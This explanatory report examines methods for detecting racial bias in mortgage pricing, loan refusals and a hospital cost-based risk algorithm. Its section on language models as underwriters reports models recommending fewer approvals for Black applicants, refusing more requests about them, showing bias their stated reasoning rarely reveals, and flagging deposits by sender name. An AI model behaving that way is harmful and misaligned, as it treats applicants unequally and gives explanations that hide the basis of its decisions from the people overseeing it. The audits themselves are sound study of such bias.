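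Suppose a lender offers everyone a $300,000 loan at 4.00 percent, or at 4.25 percent with a credit of $3,000. The second option costs $750 more a year in interest, so it is cheaper for the first four years. A buyer with little cash, or one who expects to move soon, might sensibly choose it. If Black borrowers choose it more often, they will have higher rates on average even though the lender treated everyone alike. On these terms, an average credit about $950 larger for Black borrowers would fully account for a rate gap of 7.9 basis points.

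Bartlett and colleagues had no data on points in 2019, so they tested indirectly whether white borrowers' purchases of points explained the gap. They looked at buyers with a loan-to-value ratio of exactly 80 percent and large other debts. Borrowers above 80 percent must buy mortgage insurance, so many of these buyers had probably used all their cash to reach that ratio, and few of any race could have afforded points. If points explained the gap, it should have been smaller in this group, but it was larger, at 8.7 basis points.

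Lender credits, which give borrowers cash in exchange for a higher rate, needed a separate test. A buyer whose loan-to-value ratio is well below the upper limit of a grid cell can get cash more cheaply by making a slightly smaller down payment, which doesn't raise the guarantee fee. Such buyers have little reason to take a credit, but the racial gap in rates among them was no smaller. Both tests assume that borrowers understand the grid and choose well. Many know very little about it, so neither test can replace a record of the points they paid.

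Bhutta and Hizmo, who worked at the Federal Reserve Board, studied FHA-insured purchase loans from 2014 and 2015. They linked the loans to HMDA data and to data from a pricing platform that many lenders use. The FHA fully insures these loans against default, and its premiums don't depend on credit scores. Nearly 55 percent of Black and Latino home buyers in the HMDA data used FHA loans in those years.

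Black borrowers paid interest rates about 8 basis points higher than white borrowers, and Latino borrowers about 10. When the researchers compared people with similar credit scores who used the same lender in the same place and week, the difference fell to 2 to 3 basis points. Black and Latino borrowers paid less upfront in points, which offset the remaining difference. When the researchers plotted the points for each interest rate, the schedules for minority and white borrowers were virtually identical. They found no racial difference in other upfront fees.

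Lenders still earned slightly more from Black borrowers, about $130 a loan. Investors pay more for a mortgage with a higher rate, and lenders passed only part of that extra money on to the borrower as lower upfront costs. This was a relatively poor deal for borrowers of any race, but Black borrowers received it more often, possibly because they wanted lower upfront costs.

That qualification matters because a loan officer could steer Black customers towards high-rate options and never mention the others. Bhutta and Hizmo could not rule this out, though they thought it unlikely because the differences were small and Asian borrowers had the lowest rates and paid the most points. But the rates of Asian borrowers are weak evidence about how lenders treat Black borrowers.

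The gap in lenders' earnings was much larger before the financial crisis. The economists Woodward and Hall, whom Bhutta and Hizmo cite, found that brokers typically made nearly a full point more from Black and Latino borrowers, compared with less than a tenth of a point in the later data. Federal rules introduced after the crisis stopped brokers and loan officers from earning more by selling loans with higher rates, which may explain much of the improvement.

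Bhutta and Hizmo's results are a reason not to treat a gap in interest rates alone as proof of discrimination. They don't show that points explain the rate gap on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because those borrowers generally have more savings and better credit than the borrowers in the study.

### Comparing whole menus

Zhang and Willen (2021), in *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, showed that adding points to the regression can give the wrong answer, because researchers see only the option each borrower chose and not the menu of rates and points the lender offered.

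Suppose a lender offers everyone three options: 4.50 percent with a credit of two points, 4.00 percent with no points, or 3.90 percent with a payment of two points. All the white borrowers choose the second. Half of the Black borrowers need cash and choose the first, while the other half plan to stay in their homes for decades and choose the third. Black borrowers then pay an average of 4.20 percent and white borrowers 4.00 percent, and both groups pay zero points on average. Black borrowers appear to face a penalty of 20 basis points, even though the lender offered everyone the same options.

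In their FHA sample, Zhang and Willen found that two standard ways of adjusting for points led to opposite conclusions about whether lenders discriminated. They say that a November 2019 draft by Bartlett and colleagues used one method and the journal version used the other. The journal version therefore does account for points, but in a way that is open to this objection.

Their alternative starts from choices that could not have come from the same menu. If a Black borrower paid both a higher rate and more points than a white borrower, the white borrower's menu was better, because no sensible person would turn down a loan that was cheaper in both respects. When one paid a higher rate and the other paid more points, the answer depends on how much a point can plausibly lower the rate. The smallest penalty consistent with the two choices is

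penalty = r₁ − r₂ + a × (y₁ − y₂) if the Black borrower paid more points

penalty = r₁ − r₂ − b × (y₂ − y₁) if the Black borrower paid fewer points

where r₁ and y₁ are the Black borrower's rate and points, r₂ and y₂ are the white borrower's, and a and b are the smallest and largest plausible reductions in the rate for each point.

Suppose a is 10 basis points and b is 40. A Black borrower who pays 10 basis points more in interest and one more point than a white borrower has a penalty of at least 10 + 10, or 20 basis points. If the Black borrower pays 10 basis points more in interest but half a point less, the minimum penalty is 10 − 20, or −10 basis points, which gives no evidence of a worse menu.

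Zhang and Willen calculated this for all possible pairings of the two groups' choices and kept the set with the lowest average penalty. Because this method gives lenders the benefit of the doubt, any penalty that remains can't be due to differences in what borrowers prefer.

The comparison used loans from 2018 and 2019, when Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) records included rates and points. Each Black borrower in the sample had a white counterpart with the same lender, county and month and a similar loan size, credit score and loan-to-value ratio. *Conforming* loans are those that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy.

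| Black borrowers compared with white counterparts | Conforming loans | FHA loans |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 4.8 basis points higher | 2.9 basis points higher |
| Points paid | 0.025 more | 0.03 fewer |
| Smallest average penalty consistent with the choices | 1.7 basis points | None detected |

On conforming loans, Black borrowers paid more on average in both interest and points. Averages alone can mislead, as in the example with three options, so the evidence that Black borrowers were offered worse menus is the minimum penalty of 1.7 basis points. The minimum penalty for Latino borrowers was 1.5 basis points. A penalty of 1.7 basis points on a $300,000 loan is only about $50 a year, but it is a lower bound and applies to borrowers with the same lender.

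The FHA test finds no penalty, because the two groups could have made their choices from the same set of menus. This agrees with Bhutta and Hizmo, though it doesn't prove that the menus were equal. On a $300,000 loan, the average Black borrower in the table saved about $90 upfront and paid about $87 more in interest every year, which looks like a bad bargain for anyone who keeps the loan for long.

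The penalty on conforming loans varied with the loan-to-value ratio. Black borrowers' minimum penalty was 7.4 basis points at ratios of 75 percent or less and 6.1 basis points at ratios between 75 and 80 percent. Zhang and Willen detected no penalty above 80 percent. Lenders thus seem to have treated Black borrowers worst on the safest loans, which is the opposite of what one would expect if hidden risk caused the penalty.

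Zhang and Willen suspect that lenders more readily offer discounts to creditworthy white customers who negotiate. If so, much of the gap may come from conversations with loan officers rather than from pricing software. They had no records of negotiations, so they inferred this by eliminating other explanations. Their data came mainly from smaller lenders. It included only people who took out a loan, so it would miss anyone who was driven away by a bad offer.

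Loans from 2020 show a similar difference between the two markets. National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance* describes a study by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, which found that Black and Latino borrowers paid about 6 basis points more than white borrowers on conventional purchase loans, which have no government insurance. Counting interest, points and credits, Black borrowers paid $1,583 more on a conventional loan and about $540 more on an FHA loan. These figures are for a $200,000 loan over 30 years, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*, so even the larger one averages about $53 a year.

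### When the lender keeps the risk

The grid can't be used to check loans that a lender keeps, because the lender may charge for its own estimate of the risk. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of one fintech lender, compared profits instead. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Suppose two groups pay 12 percent interest, and defaults cost the lender 4 percent on the first group's loans and 6 percent on the second's. The lender earns 8 percent from the first group and 6 percent from the second, so charging both the same rate favours the second group.

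The auditors had every input to the lender's underwriting model, which none of the mortgage researchers had. They found that its pricing favoured Black borrowers and men, partly because the model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women.

This result for one lender doesn't contradict the mortgage studies, which measured what lenders add to the price when someone else bears the default risk. The same system could underestimate a group's risk and also charge that group extra because its members shop around less. The two effects could cancel out and leave profits equal across groups, so an assessor with access to the model should check its risk predictions separately from the lender's prices.

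## Comparing refusals when credit data are missing: mortgage approvals

Studies of interest rates leave out applicants whom lenders turned down, so testing refusals for racial bias requires a separate comparison. This is harder for outsiders than comparing rates, because credit scores strongly affect who gets a mortgage and the government doesn't publish them.

### What the public record contains

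The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act data used in the interest-rate studies also cover applications that lenders refused. Each record gives the applicant's race, sex, age and income, the census tract, the size and purpose of the loan, and the lender's decision. Since the 2018 data, the public version has also included two measures that lenders rely on heavily. The *debt-to-income ratio* is the share of an applicant's monthly income that goes on debt payments. The *combined loan-to-value ratio* is the total of all loans secured on the house divided by the house's value.

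Lenders also report credit scores, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that publishes the data, removes the scores and property addresses to protect applicants' privacy. According to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB releases final policy on HMDA data disclosure* (2019), the agency also withholds the application date and the result produced by the lender's underwriting software. The newest release, from March 2026, covers 2025 records from about 4,768 lenders.

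The data are also limited to people who apply, as NCRC, a coalition of community lending groups, points out. They leave out anyone who gives up after a discouraging phone call.

### How a missing score creates a gap

Suppose lenders refuse 5 percent of applicants with high credit scores and 30 percent of those with low scores, whatever their race. Two racial groups each have 1,000 applicants. In one group 80 percent have high scores, and in the other 50 percent do.

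| | Group with 80% high scores | Group with 50% high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with a high score | 40 of 800 | 25 of 500 |
| Refused with a low score | 60 of 200 | 150 of 500 |
| Refused in total | 100 of 1,000, or 10% | 175 of 1,000, or 17.5% |

An analyst without the credit scores would report that lenders refuse the second group 1.75 times as often as the first, even though no applicant would have had a better chance of approval in the other group.

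A missing variable produces a false gap like this only if it affects the decision and differs between the groups after the analyst has adjusted for everything else. Income and debt are related to credit scores, so adjusting for them removes part of the problem, but the analyst can't tell how much without the scores. A missing variable can also hide a gap. If the group that lenders treat worse has better scores, its refusal rate may look normal.

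### The Markup's investigation

When the two new ratios became public, The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested whether they explained the racial gap in refusals. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes the method. The sample was 2,433,071 applications from 2019 for conventional loans to buy a home the applicant would live in. It included only applications that the lender had either approved and funded or refused.

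The analysis used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a refusal when the others stay the same. The model's 17 variables included race, income, loan amount, property value, the two ratios, the lender's type and size, and the share of white residents in the census tract.

| Applicants | Odds of refusal compared with similar white applicants |
|---|---|
| Black | 1.8 times |
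| Native American | 1.7 times |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.5 times |
| Latino | 1.4 times |

The Markup described Black applicants as 1.8 times "as likely" to be denied, but 1.8 is a ratio of odds, not likelihoods. Odds are refusals divided by approvals. If lenders refuse 10 of 100 white applicants, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.20, or about 17 refusals per 100 Black applicants, which is 1.67 times the white rate. The difference is small here but grows with the ratio. The Markup also reported that applicants whose debts took at least half their income were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with low debts. If lenders refused 5 percent of low-debt applicants, 46 times that rate would be an impossible 230 percent. Multiplying the odds by 46 instead gives a refusal rate of about 71 percent.

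In the invented example above, the odds ratio is 1.91, slightly higher than The Markup found for Black applicants, so a gap of the size it reported can arise without any unequal treatment. But The Markup's regression had already adjusted for income and debt, so explaining the whole gap would take a large difference in credit scores between Black and white applicants with similar incomes and debts. Among applicants for conventional loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the unadjusted median credit score was 724 for Black applicants and 759 for white applicants.

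The reporters ran the same analysis for 959 metropolitan and smaller urban areas. Most had too few applications for a meaningful result. In 89 areas, one or more groups had odds of refusal at least 1.5 times those of similar white applicants. The ratio for Black applicants in Chicago was 2.5. Seven large lenders had ratios of 2 or more for Black or Latino applicants.

The lending industry objected mainly to the missing credit scores and credit histories. The Mortgage Bankers Association said that regulators do not judge fair lending from gaps in refusal rates in these data alone. It also criticised The Markup for leaving out FHA loans, which serve people with low scores and small down payments. This second objection is weaker, because including FHA loans would have narrowed the raw gap without closing it. Lenders approved about 75 percent of white applicants for both types of loan, but 61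 percent of Black applicants for conventional loans and almost 65 percent for FHA loans.

The lenders had the credit scores that The Markup lacked. One of the seven, Fairway, said it had adjusted for credit in its own analysis and found no significant disparities. Another, Movement Mortgage, cited an internal analysis but gave no specifics. Testing such statements requires the confidential version of the federal data.

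### How lenders use underwriting software

That version also includes the recommendations of *automated underwriting systems*. The main ones are the programs that lenders run before selling a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, and a similar one from the FHA. After the loan officer helps the applicant complete the forms, the program estimates the risk of default from the applicant's credit history, debts, savings, down payment and similar facts, and checks that the loan meets the scheme's rules. It is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood.

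The program's recommendation doesn't bind the lender. An underwriter in a separate department makes the decision and can refuse someone the program accepted, perhaps because the property's appraisal was too low or the underwriter couldn't confirm the applicant's income. The underwriter can also approve someone the program rejected, for example if the applicant has a good explanation for a missed payment. Many lenders add stricter requirements of their own, known as *overlays*, such as a higher minimum credit score.

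### The comparison with credit scores

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, by three Federal Reserve economists (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), uses the confidential records to examine nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for 30-year fixed-rate loans, including refinancing and government-insured loans. Lenders refused 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants. The average credit score was 685 for Black applicants and 726 for white applicants.

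The table gives the extra refusals for each group compared with white applicants, in percentage points.

| What the comparison holds equal | Black | Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also credit score, debt, down payment, income, loan size, co-applicant, county, month and lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Adjusting for applicants' recorded details removes over three-quarters of the gap in refusal rates between Black and white applicants. Lenders refused roughly 18 of every 100 Black applicants and would have refused about 16 of every 100 white applicants with the same recorded details. For Asian applicants, who had higher average scores than white applicants, the adjustment slightly widens the gap.

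Alicia Munnell and colleagues made a similar comparison in Boston in the early 1990s and found a remaining gap of about 8 percentage points for Black and Latino applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the decline in the gap since then mainly to better compliance with fair-lending law.

#### Software, rules and discretion

The software did not use race, but it rejected 14 percent of Black applicants and 5 percent of white ones. If lenders had followed it, the racial gap in refusals would have been almost as large as the actual one. But they often overrode it. They refused about 60 percent of the people it rejected and 7 percent of those it accepted, so a rejection by the software raised the chance of refusal by about 53 points. The 9-point difference in the software's rejection rates therefore accounts for about 4.8 points (0.53 × 9) of the gap in refusals, leaving the 4.3 points shown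 in the table.

Comparing applicants with the same credit scores and other recorded details removes another 2.3 points. Much of this part probably comes from overlays, which exclude more Black applicants even if the lender applies them to everyone. The last 2 points include cases where lenders overrode the software. Compared with white applicants with the same details, Black applicants were more likely to be refused after the software had accepted them and less likely to be approved after it had rejected them.

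None of these figures measures human discretion alone, because an overlay may be an underwriter's habit or a written rule, and a lender can build it into its own software. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was also about 2 points larger at online "fintech" lenders, where people were less involved, than at other lenders.

#### What could explain the last two points

The researchers still couldn't see everything that lenders saw, such as savings or time in the current job. They used the software to test whether such facts differed between groups:

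software's recommendation = g(recorded risk, unrecorded risk)

lender's decision = h(recorded risk, unrecorded risk, other factors, race) + chance

Race can affect the lender's decision, but the software doesn't use it. The software still rejected Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same recorded risk, so the groups must differ in something else that the software uses and the researchers can't see. The 2-point gap in lenders' refusals already accounts for the software's recommendation. But a recommendation to accept doesn't show how narrowly an applicant passed, and a strict lender may refuse applicants who only just did.

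The researchers therefore measured the strictness of the 100 largest lenders by how often each refused comparable white applicants. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was 3.8 percentage points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 among the most lenient third. Judging by the software's assessments, strict lenders did not attract riskier applicants, and their borrowers with FHA and veterans' loans fell behind on payments less often. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the 2-point gap overstates unequal treatment, and they repeat this conclusion in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025.

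The pattern fits their explanation, but it doesn't rule out bias at strict lenders, where underwriters may have more occasions to use their judgement. The explanation is also less convincing for Latino and Asian applicants, because the software treated them almost exactly like white applicants with the same recorded risk. Lenders probably refused them more often because of something the software did not use.

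Lenders attributed many of the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or details they could not verify. That may be accurate, but whether an application was complete and verifiable may also have depended on how much help the applicant received. In a national survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays. A lender that helps white applicants correct a form but lets other people's applications lapse treats applicants unequally before it makes any formal decision.

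### When equal scores hide unequal treatment

Adjusting for credit scores tests only whether lenders treat people with the same file alike. Critics of such adjustments reply that the file itself may be unfair. If a worker loses a job because of discrimination and misses payments, a lender may refuse them a loan because of their low credit score, a reason that appears neutral. Bhutta and colleagues accept this, but they did not study earlier discrimination or test whether every factor that lenders use is justified.

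The score can also be less accurate for one group. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 80 of whom would repay a loan. Suppose also that the score classifies 95 percent of people correctly in one group but only 80 percent in the other, and that the lender refuses everyone with a low score.

| | Accurate scores | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but refused | 4 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
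| Would not repay, and refused | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Refused in total | 23 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

The lender refuses everyone with a low score and accepts everyone with a high one, so an assessor who compares people with equal scores finds no gap in refusal rates between the groups. But among people who would repay, it refuses 5 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other.

In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found this problem in the US mortgage market, where credit scores predict default less precisely for minority applicants, largely because their credit files contain less information. Part of the gap that disappears when researchers adjust for scores may therefore result from poor data that harms reliable applicants. That part is not evidence that underwriters treat people with equal scores differently. Better records might remove it, but stricter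 enforcement against underwriters would not. For example, Fannie Mae's program began to consider rent payments after the years that Bhutta and colleagues studied, which gives people who have borrowed little a way to show that they pay on time.

A more sophisticated model is a less certain remedy. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared predictions of mortgage default from traditional models and machine learning. Black and Latino borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to gain from switching to machine learning. Yet Bhutta and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that better models could slightly reduce the gap in refusals. Both findings can hold because a modest improvement in predicted risk can get a borderline applicant approved, while larger improvements for other people lower their interest rates. A lender considering a new model should therefore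 check its effects on approvals and interest rates separately.

Controlling for neighbourhood can also hide discrimination against places. The Markup adjusted for the white share of each census tract, which might have reduced the racial gap it measured for a lender that avoided everyone in Black neighbourhoods. When Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants within the same tract, their results barely changed, which suggests that neighbourhood played little part in the gap that remained.

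### Language models as underwriters

The underwriting programs of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA are in daily use. The lender's model that *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* audited on about 80,000 personal loans was also in daily use. Researchers have tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on loan files in experiments, but not on decisions about real applicants.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues carried out the first such audit in finance (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, 2024). They chose mortgages as a test case, not because they expected lenders to underwrite with an off-the-shelf chatbot. They took 1,000 real applications from the public data and made six versions of each, pairing each race label (Black or white) with each of three credit scores (640, 715 or 790). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what rate.

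The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical files, and it also suggested higher interest rates. Because the researchers had set the credit scores, no missing variable could explain the gap, which was largest for applicants with low scores. Of eight models available in April 2024, five recommended fewer approvals for Black applicants. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, answered nearly every request about white applicants but only 74 percent of those about Black applicants.

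US lenders may not use race in these decisions, so a lawful system should avoid the situation tested when race was stated. In a more realistic version, the researchers replaced the race label with names that most Americans associate with Black or white people, and the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points. When they varied the applicant's city instead, they found no significant difference in approvals. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap even when race was stated, while telling it to obey fair-lending law removed about 70 percent of the gap.

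Later tests do not agree on which group the models favour. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) gave mortgage files with a stated race to smaller models whose weights are public, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and found that the interest rates they recommended differed by race. The differences were generally smaller when the prompt included more financial details. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 favoured minority applicants by 6 percentage points in a non-mortgage loan-approval task. Its reasoning mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7 percent of cases, so a lender reading the model's explanations would almost never have noticed the bias.

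*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (October 2026) compared 18 models' ratings of credit applicants with identical finances. Black women with degrees received the highest average rating and white men without degrees the lowest, a difference of 2.94 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Because these groups differ in race, sex and education, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of race.

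Models may be biased internally even when their decisions are equal. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 paired mortgage prompts with Black and white names to examine both the models' answers and their internal workings. It describes the answers as fair and the workings as biased, which is a reason to retest after any change to the model or the prompt.

A prompt that shows one credit file under four names looks like a discrimination test, and a model may respond to that. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) therefore also used prompts in which the files differed in quality, balanced so that every racial group had equally good files across the experiment. It concluded that such choices in test design can affect the result about as much as the applicant's group does. A lender would learn more from testing its own model with its own prompts than from any published average.

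A language model could also affect an application without deciding it. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on preparing mortgage files, including spotting deposits from abroad in bank statements. The researchers added transfers that differed only in the sender's name. Seven models classified transfers from people with English names as foreign 15.7 percent of the time, and the rate for other names was on average 58 percentage points higher. The researchers' own system reduced the difference to 33 points. The test compared names by language, not race. However, a lender that asked for documents about every flagged deposit would require far more paperwork from some applicants than from others, giving their applications more chances to end as "incomplete".

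## Checking what a score predicts: medical cost used as a measure of need

Researchers who study mortgages argue about facts they can't see, but they mostly accept that a lender should predict whether a borrower will repay. In the medical case, the researchers could see nearly everything, and the problem was that the software predicted how much a patient's care would cost when the hospital wanted to know who was ill.

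### From benefit to need to cost

A care-management programme pays for dedicated nurses and extra appointments with primary care doctors, so a hospital can offer places to only a few patients. Ideally it would choose those whose health would improve most. That means estimating how each patient would fare with the programme and without it, and no record contains both. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Developers then make another substitution and predict next year's spending instead of need:

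benefit from the programme ≈ need for care ≈ next year's medical cost

Cost is a convenient stand-in for medical need because, as Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, many data sets include it and it needs no cleaning. Illness is harder to measure because its signs are spread across blood pressure readings, test results, prescriptions and hospital stays. The software's maker was also following common practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used programs of this kind, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

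In an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer explained that the hospital ran the software three times a year. Doctors reviewed only the cases of patients who scored at or above the 55th percentile, so a lower score alone excluded a patient.

According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), the researchers came across the racial bias during routine checks on the hospital's data, while studying the effects of such programmes. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, who had reported their own race. The hospital treated them under contracts that made it bear part of the financial risk of their care. All had insurance, 71 percent from commercial insurers and the rest from Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people.

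The researchers had data for about 100,000 *patient-years*, each covering one patient for one year. The data included the software's inputs, its score and the patient's later records. Outsiders hardly ever get all of this for a commercial product.

### Testing the score against cost and illness

The raw figures do not show a disadvantage for Black patients. The average Black patient scored at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th. The automatic cut-off at the 97th percentile selected about 4.5 percent of Black patient-years and 2.8 percent of white ones, so the impact ratio for white patients is about 0.63. The four-fifths rule was written for employment, but an assessor who applied it here would conclude that the software disadvantaged white patients.

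But the Black patients were also sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.20 for white patients. About 44 percent of Black patients had high blood pressure, compared with 29 percent of white patients, and 22 percent had uncomplicated diabetes, compared with 8 percent. A fair system would therefore select Black patients more often, but the raw figures can't show how much more often.

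The calibration test compares patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues ran it with two outcomes from the following year, cost and illness.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

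The score is roughly calibrated for cost. Black patients later had slightly higher costs than white patients with the same score, but the differences were small across the range of scores. A developer who checked the software only against cost, the target it was built to predict, would have passed it.

Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the score where the system automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had, on average, one more chronic condition than white patients.

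A count of conditions treats mild and severe cases alike, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies of other patients, differences of that size imply death rates 7.6 percent and 30 percent higher, respectively. The researchers did not count deaths at the hospital.

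High scores got patients into a programme meant to improve their health, which could have distorted the comparison by making these patients healthier a year later. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

### Where the errors fall

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, so they released an artificial data set that imitates them. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), Modenesi, Chen and colleagues used this data set to find for which patients the score was inaccurate. They converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and sorted the patient-years into five groups, each with similar medical histories.

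Overall, the converted score predicted 1.35 conditions per patient-year, close to the recorded 1.36, as expected of a conversion fitted to data from the same source. The errors within groups were large. The score predicted 0.78 too few conditions for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the total, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many for the four healthier groups. In a separate grouping, it predicted 4.3 conditions for the 3 percent of patient-years with kidney disease and the most earlier conditions, but the actual average was 7.7.

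The score's shortfall was 0.65 conditions greater for Black patients than for white patients, partly because 49 percent of Black patient-years and 33 percent of white patient-years fell in the sickest group, where the score was too low for both. The error in that group was about 1.2 conditions worse than the average error elsewhere, so the 16-percentage-point difference accounts for roughly 0.2 of the 0.65. Most of the rest comes from a gap in the shortfall between Black and white patients within the same group, which was 0.61 conditions in the sickest group.

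Repairing the model to recognise severe illness better would help everyone in the sickest group, and Black patients most often, but it would not necessarily close the gap between Black and white patients with similar histories. The findings describe the artificial data, which may not match the original patients in such detail.

### How the score can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for a white patient and $2,400 for a Black patient. Then

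number of conditions = cost ÷ cost per condition

If a white patient and a Black patient will each cost $12,000 next year, a perfect forecast of cost gives them the same score. But at $3,000 per condition, the white patient has 4 conditions, while the Black patient, at $2,400 per condition, has 5. Neither improving the forecast nor leaving race out of the inputs can remove this difference, because it lies in the target, which is cost.

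At the hospital, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Some conditions are more expensive than others, so the researchers also compared patients with the same specific conditions. The gap fell to $1,144, so the mix of illnesses explains only about a third of the original gap. The problem isn't visible in total spending, because Black patients were sicker and therefore cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540.

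Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This pattern suggests that many of them received care late, after an illness had become severe.

Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute it partly to poverty, which makes care harder to get, and partly to race itself, through discrimination or mistrust between patients and doctors. The best evidence they cite for the effect of race is a trial in Oakland, California, that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the preventive care the doctor recommended.

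The hospital data do not show how much each cause contributes to the spending gap. An assessor does not need to know this to establish that cost is a poor measure of need, but a hospital that wanted to close the gap would.

### Two estimates of the effect

The study contains two widely quoted increases in the share of Black patients selected, and they answer different questions.

The larger figure comes from a simulation of selection in which Black and white patients at the cut-off are equally ill. The researchers took a white patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next pair was equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Among roughly 3,000 selected patient-years, that is an increase from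 about 530 to about 1,400.

Nature reported that 46.5 percent of the patients selected by an unbiased algorithm would be Black. That figure comes from a simulation that no hospital could use to select patients, because it uses their race and their health in the following year, which is unknown at the time of selection. The simulation also brings in only Black patients from below the cut-off. Ranking everyone by illness would bring in very sick white patients too, so it would probably raise the Black share by less.

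The smaller increase comes from models that a hospital could use. The researchers trained three such models on two-thirds of the data, using the same method and leaving out race as an input. The models differed only in the target they were trained to predict. *Avoidable costs* are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. For each model, the table describes the highest-scoring 3 percent of patients in the remaining third of the data.

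| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The 14.1 percent is lower than the simulation's 17.7 percent because this cost model was trained on the hospital's own patients and the commercial software on national data.

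In the table, the patients chosen for chronic conditions account for about a quarter less of total spending than those chosen for cost, but for almost the same share of avoidable costs and 41 percent more of the chronic conditions. A hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore lose very little by choosing patients for chronic conditions instead of cost. If it compared the models only on avoidable costs, it would hardly notice a difference between the first and last rows, although those two models select very different groups of people.

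Later work with other methods also supports predicting illness rather than cost. Modenesi and colleagues trained one model on cost and another on chronic conditions. Training on conditions reduced the racial gap in predicted illness by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. They also found a gap between men and women, which a check for race alone would miss. Compared with its predictions for men, the cost model overstated women's conditions by 0.73, so men would have had to be sicker than women to get the same score. The commercial score had only a small gap of this kind.

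*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* measures how readily a model can learn from each group's data. This measure differed between Black and white high-risk patients when predicted cost determined who was high-risk, but not when predicted chronic conditions did. Differences remained among lower-risk patients.

The choice of target can also correct an older bias. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer described a study of knee X-rays. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look the same to a radiologist. Radiologists grade such X-rays on a scale developed from white, male coal miners in England in the 1940s and 1950s. Obermeyer's team trained a model to predict patients' reported pain instead of the radiologist's grade. For everyone, the model's scores explained pain better than the grades did, and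 the improvement was greatest for Black patients.

### What doctors changed

Optum, the part of UnitedHealth Group that makes the software, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". It said that the cost model was only one of the things a hospital should consider, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. Biased scores might do little harm if doctors corrected them.

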